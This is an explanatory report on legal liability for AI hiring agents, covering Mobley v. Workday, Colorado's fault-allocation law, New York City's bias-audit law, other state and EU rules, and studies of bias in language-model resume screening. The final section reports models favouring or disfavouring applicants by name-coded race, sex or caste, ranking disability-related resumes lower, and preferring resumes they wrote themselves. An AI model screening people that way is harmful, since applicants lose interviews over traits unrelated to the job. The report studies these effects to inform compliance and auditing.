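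According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs have a bigger problem. Judge Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. She has also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) refers to evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel", because they had not subpoenaed any third parties three months after receiving Workday's customer list.

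Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday was a legal agent. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing compares a motion to dismiss to a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that there would be no claim even if every allegation were true. Workday has lost most of those arguments, but the parties have yet to argue the facts. Breaking up the collective would leave its members to sue individually, but it would not undo the 2024 ruling on legal agents.

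### When the hiring agent makes every decision

An applicant's case against the vendor gets stronger as the employer delegates more of the hiring process. A vendor whose agent runs the whole process could not use much of Workday's defence. It could hardly argue that recruiters decide whom to reject, or that they are free to ignore the AI's scores, if no recruiter sees those scores. There would also be little doubt that the AI had screened any given applicant.

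Delegating the hiring process gives the applicant a second party to sue, but it doesn't weaken the case against the employer. The employer still rejected the applicant using a method it chose, and a disparate impact claim doesn't require it to have known more than that. Intentional discrimination, however, is harder to prove if the employer knew nothing more.

A hiring agent could also revive the employment agency theory. The theory failed against Workday because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that the company finds candidates. A hiring agent that searches through profiles and writes to people who have not applied does find candidates, so its vendor might be an employment agency when sourcing and a legal agent when screening. Employment agencies may not refuse to refer people on prohibited grounds, and someone the search passed over could claim that the vendor did this. One obstacle is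 Workday's argument that Title VII and the ADA do not allow disparate impact claims against employment agencies. Lin did not need to decide that question.

Even when an agent acts with full autonomy, its vendor is not responsible for every rejection. If the employer tells the agent to reject anyone without a degree and it does, the vendor can argue that its product only applied the employer's rule, as a spreadsheet would. That argument fails if the employer asks for "strong communicators" and the model decides who they are. Both instructions may be in the same prompt, so a log of which one eliminated each applicant is evidence of who is liable.

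### Model providers, staffing firms and employers that build their own

General-purpose language models are hard to place in Lin's distinction. Unlike a spreadsheet, a model evaluates applicants and produces the score that eliminates them. But a company becomes a legal agent only if someone delegates work to it. If a provider sells access to its model and never learns that a vendor has built recruiting software on it, no employer has delegated hiring work to the provider. A federal claim against that provider would therefore probably fail, although the point has not been tested in *Mobley*. The provider's legal position is much worse if it promotes the model for screening applicants or helps a vendor adapt it for that purpose, and if it sells a hiring agent itself, it is a vendor.

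A staffing firm that screens applicants for a client is a traditional legal agent, and if it also finds the workers, it is probably an employment agency too. Using an AI hiring agent instead of its own recruiters doesn't change the legal position of the firm or the client. An applicant could argue that the vendor is liable as the staffing firm's legal agent, even if the vendor has no contract with the client, because the definition of an employment agency in Title VII and the ADEA includes "an agent of such a person".

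An employer that builds its own hiring agent usually has nobody to share the liability with. It will also struggle to claim ignorance, because the applicant's lawyers can request the prompts, test results and design emails in its files. The same applies to a company that gives a general-purpose AI assistant access to its inbox and tells it to fill a vacancy, even if nobody there thinks of this as building a hiring agent. The federal thresholds are 15 employees for Title VII and the ADA and 20 for the ADEA, but state law may still cover smaller companies.

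### How Colorado divides the fault

Unlike the federal statutes, Colorado's new law has a formula for dividing responsibility between an employer and a vendor that are both liable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI act and covers decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. The law gives applicants no new right to sue, but if they sue under the state's existing discrimination laws over a decision that an automated decision tool materially influenced, the court must allocate fault between employer and vendor according to their relative fault. The enacted text contains no "reasonable care" standard, although Mills attributes one to the act.

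The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the tool in a way the vendor "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, so a vendor whose manual describes its product as decision support can still be liable for automatic rejection if its website promises it. This test would be awkward for Workday, which told Lin that it does not screen applicants out. Its website, as quoted in the complaint, offered to speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises vendors to set out the intended uses clearly in the product's documentation. Vendors should also make sure their sales staff read that documentation, since marketing claims count under the test.

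The vendor is not liable under this part of the act if the employer uses the tool in a way that meets none of those descriptions. The act does not create joint and several liability, which lets an applicant collect the whole sum from either defendant, but it keeps that rule where existing law already provides it.

Under Colorado law, a model provider can also count as a developer, as the vendor does, because the term covers any company that designs or markets a component for use in these tools. The provider is not a developer if someone builds its component into a tool without its "actual knowledge". This protects a provider that could not have known, but it also gives providers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. An employer that builds a tool purely for its own use isn't a developer either, though it remains liable as the deployer.

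The act also restricts indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a provision that voids any clause indemnifying a party for its own discriminatory acts, and they recommend an immediate review of vendor contracts. Neither the employer nor the vendor can shift its own share of liability to the other by contract, including through the vendor's standard terms. However, an employer's promise to cover the vendor is still valid if the employer used the tool in an unintended way and the vendor had supplied the documentation that the act requires. Both companies may also insure themselves.

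It is less clear whether a vendor may still promise to cover an employer for harm caused by the vendor's model. The act voids indemnities for liability that results from "the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions". Holland & Knight takes "own" to refer to the party receiving the money, which seems the natural reading and would make the promise valid. A vendor that wanted to get out of the promise could argue that the act also voids indemnities for harm caused by the party paying.

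### An employer raises the pass mark

Suppose a vendor's tool scores resumes from 0 to 100 and comes with a pass mark of 60. An employer in Colorado has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the women score about three points lower on average, for reasons unrelated to the job. The employer has too many people to interview, so it raises the pass mark to 80.

| Pass mark | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
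|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (vendor's default) | 500 | 420 | 0.84 |
| 80 (employer's choice) | 100 | 69 | 0.69 |

Both rows use the same model and scores. A higher pass mark magnifies the effect of a small difference in average scores, and here it takes the ratio below four-fifths.

The vendor will argue that its tool met the four-fifths rule until the employer changed the pass mark. The employer will reply that the pass mark is the same for everyone and that the model produced the gap. It can add that even at the default pass mark, with a thousand applicants in each group, 80 fewer women than men passed, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Both arguments have merit, and a court could reasonably find both parties at fault.

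The employer's and vendor's shares of fault would depend heavily on the vendor's documentation. If the vendor gave customers a slider and told them to set the pass mark wherever they liked, a pass mark of 80 is a documented use. If the damages are $500,000 and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the employer, the employer owes $300,000 and the vendor owes $200,000. A contract term that requires the vendor to pay the employer's share is void.

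Now suppose the vendor had warned in the manual that it had tested the tool only with pass marks between 50 and 70, and the contract forbade customers to use any others. The employer would probably owe the full $500,000. If the employer had also promised to cover the vendor's costs in such a case, the vendor could enforce that promise. The vendor would lose this protection if its support staff had helped the employer set the pass mark to 80, because the vendor would then have configured that use itself.

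The new pass mark would not protect the vendor from liability under federal law, at least on Lin's reasoning, because the vendor's model still produced the scores to which the employer applied it. The vendor would be better off if the employer had applied its cut-off to something the model had not scored, such as years of experience.

### What a contract can still do

A contract can divide the cost between the companies, within limits like Colorado's, but it can't stop an applicant from suing either of them. It is more useful for specifying who controls the settings and who keeps the evidence. The example above would be much easier to resolve if the contract stated who may change the pass mark and within what range, and required the software to log every change.

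The contract should let the vendor, the employer or an outside auditor test the tool against real outcomes. Workday's customer contracts prohibit it from looking at applicants' confidential personal data without a court order. This protects privacy, but it may leave a vendor unable to check its own tool against outcomes, while the employer has the outcomes but can't examine the model. Duane Morris recommends that employers review their audit rights, along with the vendor's warranties and indemnities. Both parties should also expect opposing lawyers to request any records that show what they knew. In *Mobley*, the court ordered Workday to produce its federal equal-employment filings because they were relevant to its knowledge of possible disparities, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

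Connecticut lets employers hand their notice duties to the vendor by contract once those duties begin in October 2027, but the contract must state explicitly which duties the vendor takes on. Employers should also find out what happens when the model provider replaces the underlying model, since the same resumes may then get different scores. Colorado requires vendors to notify employers of material updates, but a vendor can't report a model change it doesn't know about, so its contract with the model provider needs to guarantee advance notice.

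## Laws that require a bias audit or give weight to one

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. California and Connecticut leave the audit voluntary but let it count as evidence if an applicant sues. The European Union regulates how vendors build recruitment systems but has postponed most of its requirements until December 2027.

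### Which tools the New York law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer to screen applicants with an automated decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

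The law clearly covers a hiring agent that rejects applicants without human review. An employer whose recruiters look at an AI score alongside the resume can argue that its tool isn't covered, because it is hard to measure how much weight a recruiter gave the score. The law should apply if recruiters in practice reject everyone with a low score. But the employer is the first to decide whether it applies, and that decision stands unless the city investigates.

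The computer must also have helped choose which inputs matter or how much weight to give them. The law would not cover the age cut-offs that the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of using, because a person wrote them. The rules also exclude transcription software. If speech recognition transcribes accented speech incorrectly, only the audit of the interview scores might reveal the problem.

The law applies to screening at any point after someone has applied for a specific job. It does not apply when an employer searches a resume bank, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, according to the official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer can therefore leave its hiring agent's advertising and sourcing out of the audit. The law applies only if the job is based at a New York City office at least part of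 the time, the job is remote but attached to an office in the city, or an employment agency in the city is using the tool.

Neither the law nor the rules settle whether a hiring agent that screens, interviews and ranks applicants counts as one tool or three. An audit of the whole agent could find fair overall results even if one stage is unfair, and under *Connecticut v. Teal* fair overall results are not a defence. An employer would be wise to ask for separate figures for each stage.

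### What the auditor has to calculate

An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers, so the vendor can choose the auditor even though it has the most to lose from a bad result. The employer is still responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

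If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women or Hispanic men. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scored above the median for all applicants. The group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

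The city's rules illustrate the second method with an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Some of the results are:

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

An employer could publish this table and keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. The department's guidance says that a bad result does not require the employer to act under this law, but that the discrimination laws still apply. The groups in the table are also very small. Only three Asian women scored above the median, and two more would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.56.

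The scoring rate can also miss a disparity that appears at a high pass mark. In the earlier example of an employer that raised its pass mark from 60 to 80, women's impact ratio fell to 0.69, well below four-fifths. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 46% of the women and 54% of the men are above the overall median, so an audit based on scoring rates would report a ratio of about 0.85, which is above four-fifths.

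Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. In the city's other worked example, which has about 2,600 applicants, Native American women are the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. There are only 17 of them, so the auditor could have left that ratio out, which would be reasonable because selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90. But the exemption depends on a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough people for a meaningful ratio.

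### Whose data the audit uses

The audit must normally use records of real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. An employer may rely on an audit of many companies' pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. A hotel could therefore publish reassuring ratios that come mostly from banks' applicants and barely reflect its own. Such an audit would also do little to support a Title VII defence, which depends on the particular job.

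If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The department doesn't define that threshold or specify what the test data should look like. It also lets employers limit the data to particular periods or regions if the summary explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses Local Law 144 as its case study, notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements, demographic coverage and the impact ratios themselves among the law's problems. They work for a firm that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in broader audits, but the gaps are clear from the rules themselves.

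Auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex from their names or by using software. This avoids one source of error, but the ratios then leave out applicants who don't state their race or sex. The summary has to report how many were left out.

An audit is valid for a year, and the rules do not expressly require a new one if the vendor replaces the underlying language model during that time. An applicant could argue that the new model makes the hiring agent a new, unaudited tool. An employer that wants the audit to describe its current system would still need to repeat it after such a change.

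### What the audit leaves out

The audit required by Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An employer can therefore comply fully without testing for disability discrimination or for age discrimination, the central claim in *Mobley*. The audit also does not cover the pay range or the salary in each offer. If a hiring agent advanced men and women at identical rates but offered women less, its impact ratios would show no disparity between them.

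The audit also does not test whether the scores predict performance at work, so it would not help an employer show under federal law that its process is job-related. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State law now requires similar proof. An applicant's lawyer can use a low ratio on the employer's website to begin building a discrimination case.

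### Publication, notices and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, or link to one from there. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it started using the tool and keep everything online for six months after it last uses the tool.

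The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough, so an employer that posted one a month ago can screen today's applicants immediately.

The notice must also explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation. The city's rules do not require the employer to provide another process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out". An applicant with a disability may still be entitled to an accommodation under other laws.

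An employer can be fined at most $500 the first time it breaks the law, and $500 to $1,500 for every violation after that. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year could cost between $182,500 and $546,500. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so fines could add up for an employer whose hiring agent screens thousands of people. The law applies these fines to missing audits and notices, whatever the ratios are. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles complaints of discrimination, and the law preserves any right applicants already have to sue.

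### Weak enforcement until 2025

Few employers published audit reports or notices in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law, because it may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits or use them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for all audits that were public by early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

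In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the public posting.

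That does not mean half of employers break the law, because one company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, and nobody has fully investigated them. All 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out those that published nothing, which would have the most serious violations.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to test the system, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if the helpline worked, most violations would go unreported, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that the employer used a tool.

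The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, and it did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the new complaint procedures because they leave the city dependent on complaints from applicants, who can't see the violations.

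The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in a speech shortly before an October 2026 City Council hearing on AI, Levine outlined a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's bigger budget, larger staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated decision tools for employment. Law firms have a commercial reason to predict tough enforcement, and many of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern pricing, fees and subscriptions. Still, an employer would be unwise to assume that the next two years will bring as little enforcement as the first two.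 The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Testing as evidence in California and Connecticut

California's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision tools. They make anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant to both an applicant's claim and the employer's defence, though they do not require an audit. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded to them. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' obligations in the state as increasingly complex.

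A test that finds no disparity can help rebut a claim that one exists, and prompt action on a bad result may help show that the employer did not intend to discriminate. But testing is not a safe harbour. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.6 and does nothing has produced evidence against itself. An audit that does only what Local Law 144 requires would be weak evidence for an employer accused of age discrimination in California, because that law does not require testing for age.

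Connecticut's SB 5 is more tentative. Under the act, a court or the state's human rights commission "may" consider evidence of anti-bias testing and similar efforts (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*), but they don't have to, and the clause doesn't fix the evidence's weight. A judge could probably have considered relevant testing anyway, so the clause, together with the rule that using the tool is no defence, mainly encourages employers to test. From October 2027 the act will also require employers to give applicants a notice stating the tool's trade name and purpose, the personal data it analyses and the sources of that data.

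Illinois's HB 3773 requires a notice but no audit. The state's draft rules on the content of the notice were more detailed than the statute, but Cunningham and Witt report that Illinois had postponed them as of June 2026. Colorado's 2024 act would have required employers to complete regular impact assessments, but the 2026 replacement dropped that duty. An employer in Colorado may still want to test its hiring agent, because a court dividing fault between employer and vendor will want to know what each of them checked.

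### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, including those that place targeted job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It therefore covers advertising, which Local Law 144 does not. Some systems that perform only a narrow preparatory task are exempt, but not systems that profile people, as a hiring agent does.

Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the act calls the "provider". The vendor must manage the system's risks, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The act lets vendors process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. For recruitment systems, the vendor normally carries out its own conformity assessment and then registers the system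 in an EU database. The act covers more of the system's design than New York's law does, but it does not require vendors to use an independent auditor or publish selection rates.

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. A company that uses a general-purpose AI assistant to select candidates may become the provider, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then have the vendor's duties as well as its own. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

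These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems, largely because the technical standards were not ready. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors will probably argue about whether replacing the underlying language model counts as such a change.

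Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so a voice interviewer in the EU may assess an applicant's answers but not score how nervous or enthusiastic the applicant sounds.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. It singled out Colorado's 2024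 act, on the grounds that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike the law down as unconstitutional, or Congress could override it by statute. Until one of them does, employers have to comply with the state and city laws. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt still described the federal position as uncertain and advised national employers to expect more state and local requirements within a year.

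The order's complaint about false results does not apply well to Local Law 144, because the city does not require anyone to change a tool's output. Opponents would have a better argument that the city violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish information. The order objects to some compulsory disclosures on that ground. The city could reply that it requires employers to publish only factual statistics about their own tools.

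A federal statute that overrode only laws specific to AI would probably put audit and notice requirements at greater risk than ordinary discrimination law. An applicant could still bring a disparate impact claim under a state law that covers every method of hiring, and the employer's own test results could still be evidence.

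## What tests of language models have found about bias in resume screening

Most published tests of bias in AI hiring cover only resume screening. They are paired audits, which change the applicant's name and keep the rest of the resume the same. Early tests found a preference for names common among White Americans, as experiments on human recruiters had. In later tests, most models released in 2024 or later showed either no clear preference or a small one for Black and female applicants. The direction of the preference still varies with the model and the question it is asked.

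### The human baseline

An employer that gives up its hiring agent will go back to human recruiters, so the agent should be compared with them. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a lower figure of 1.6 points, based on comparing applications sent to the same employer for the same kind of job.

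The same gap in percentage points can be a large or small disparity, depending on the callback rate. In an earlier experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names, about 3.2 points lower than the rate for applicants with White-sounding names. Applicants with White-sounding names therefore received 50% more callbacks, and the impact ratio was about 0.67. At a company that calls back nearly everyone, the same gap would give a ratio close to 1.

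### The reversal since 2023

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. They ranked resumes by how closely their numbers matched those of a job description. The models strongly favoured White-associated names, and favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), their summary of the study, reports that discrimination was especially marked against Black men. Chat models work differently, by reading a resume and answering a question, so the result doesn't carry over to them. It could still apply to sourcing if a hiring agent uses embedding models to search profiles.

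Gao and colleagues repeated the Kline experiment with 14 language models in place of recruiters. They took about 6,000 adverts for entry-level US jobs and constructed pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. They told each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed by race, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex. These are the results for eight of them, in percentage points:

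| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 towards White names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None clear | 5.80 towards women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 towards Black names | 1.85 towards women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 towards Black names | 0.84 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
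| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 1.04 towards Black names | 0.63 towards women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None clear | None clear |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 towards Black names | 0.67 towards women |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour White-coded or male-coded names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-coded names, although two of those results are too weak to rely on because testing 14 models at once makes chance findings more likely. The other four showed no clear racial gap. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women.

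Most of these gaps are far too small to fail the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so a gap of 2.12 points gives Black applicants an impact ratio of about 0.98. The same gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because the model rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than White applicants. Only one of the audit's 27 results falls below the rule's 0.8 threshold. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, which gives men a ratio of 0.79.

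Names can change many individual decisions even when the gap between groups is small. With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the answer in 15% of pairs. Of those changes, 2,183 favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 favoured the White one, so most of them cancelled out. Some probably have nothing to do with race, because a model may react to any change of name. Even so, an applicant rejected because of such a change has lost an interview over a name.

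Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stage at which companies teach a model how to behave, first overcorrected for bias in the training data and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, going from favouring White names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024 and showing no clear gap in 2026. Other companies' models fit it less well, since GLM-5.1, the newest in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black-coded names. The account also depends on a single model from 2023, and the audit did not compare any model before and after post-training. Size may also matter, since Llama-3.3-70B, a larger relative of the model with the biggest racial gap, showed no clear racial gap.

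The researchers also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning and allowed only a one-word answer. A hiring agent will often let the model reason first, so the reassuring result may not apply there.

An employer cannot defend a preference for Black or female applicants by arguing that it corrects past discrimination by others. Title VII protects White and male applicants too, and the employer will rarely have chosen or known about the preference.

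Averages by race and by sex can also hide bias against a combined group. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 resumes and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. An audit that reported race and sex only separately could miss this, which is a good reason for New York's requirement to report combinations of the two.

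### Why different tests favour different groups

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two matched resumes, one with a male first name and one with a female first name. He asked each model to pick the better candidate, then repeated the test with the names swapped. All 22 favoured the female names. The models chose the female-named candidate in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions across 70 professions, according to Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*. The models included GPT-4o and Grok-2, which are now about two years old.

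When Rozado asked the models to rate one resume at a time, the difference between men and women was negligible. The two results are compatible because a very slight leaning can decide a choice between two equally good resumes but barely changes a score. A hiring agent does both tasks. It compares each resume with a threshold, which is like rating it alone, and it ranks similar applicants for a few places, which is closer to a forced choice. An agent could therefore treat men and women almost equally when screening and still favour women when ranking.

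When forced to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, some language models favour the man and others the woman. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) put about 40 million queries to small open models, using job adverts from India's national careers portal. The models recommended the woman from 1.4% of the time (Ministral) to 87.3% (Gemma). *Are Open Source Hiring Bots Biased Toward Men?*, a news report on the study, adds that women did worst for better-paid jobs. The models were 2024 versions with seven to nine billion parameters, small enough for an employer to run on its own computers. An employer that switches between them to save money could reverse the direction of its bias.

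The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the kind of answer it is asked for. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit but estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues' experiment. Besides different names, the second experiment gave men and women different descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", so names explain only part of its result.

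Adding detail to the prompt can increase the bias. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks (2025), who gave models realistic context about the hiring process and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest racial gap in the fourteen-model audit. A real hiring agent has a long prompt about the company and the role, so a test with a two-sentence prompt may understate the bias.

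The preference for women also appears outside English. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 anonymised resumes into the standard Japanese format and tried each with 12 male and 12 female first names. Five models scored them from 1 to 10 for management and clerical roles. Female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, roughly equivalent to one extra point for one woman in six. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was weaker in DeepSeek-V3 and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Without names, the effect nearly disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the work histories in Japanese from an English-language collection, so the experiment is a better test of Japanese names and prompts than of real Japanese applicants.

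In India, surnames can indicate caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), an audit, tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. It used 210 resumes for 14 jobs, with 80 versions of each resume, to compare surnames from the constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames. It found no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Earlier Indian studies disagree, and one cited in the audit found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

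Individual scores in the audit still varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one surgeon's resume 70 under the name "Rahul Tiwari" and 30 under "Rahul Damor", which has a Scheduled Tribe surname. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a legal resume 78 under "Sneha Yadav", a name from the study's protected group, and 55 under "Sneha Jha". Roy and colleagues picked out these examples after seeing the results, so these are probably among the most extreme of many comparisons. But the examples do show that a test can find no bias between groups even when a system's treatment of individuals is close to arbitrary. An outcome audit would miss that problem because the arbitrary decisions average out.

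### Age, disability and AI-written resumes

Human recruiters also discriminate on grounds that get less attention than race and sex. A meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues (2023), cited by Keita and colleagues, covered nearly all the experiments of this type published between 2005 and 2020. It found that discrimination against older and disabled candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

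The name experiments didn't test whether language models discriminate by age. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age, and Keita and colleagues kept the age band constant across all versions of a resume. A good result on names is therefore not evidence that an employer's hiring agent treats a 58-year-old fairly. This gap is serious because the main claim in *Mobley v. Workday* is about age.

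Glazko and colleagues (2024), cited by Keita and colleagues, added disability-related awards to a resume, and GPT-4 ranked it lower than an otherwise identical resume without them. An award should make a resume stronger, so the reference to disability evidently lowered the ranking. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. This problem is hard to find with an outcome audit because few applicants disclose a disability, and an employer may never have enough of them to compare.

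Language models also favour resumes they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 resumes that people had written before AI writing tools became common, and had seven models write their own versions. Each model then compared its version with the human one. After controlling for writing quality, most of the models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was among the most biased. Models favoured their own resumes less consistently when they compared them with another model's.

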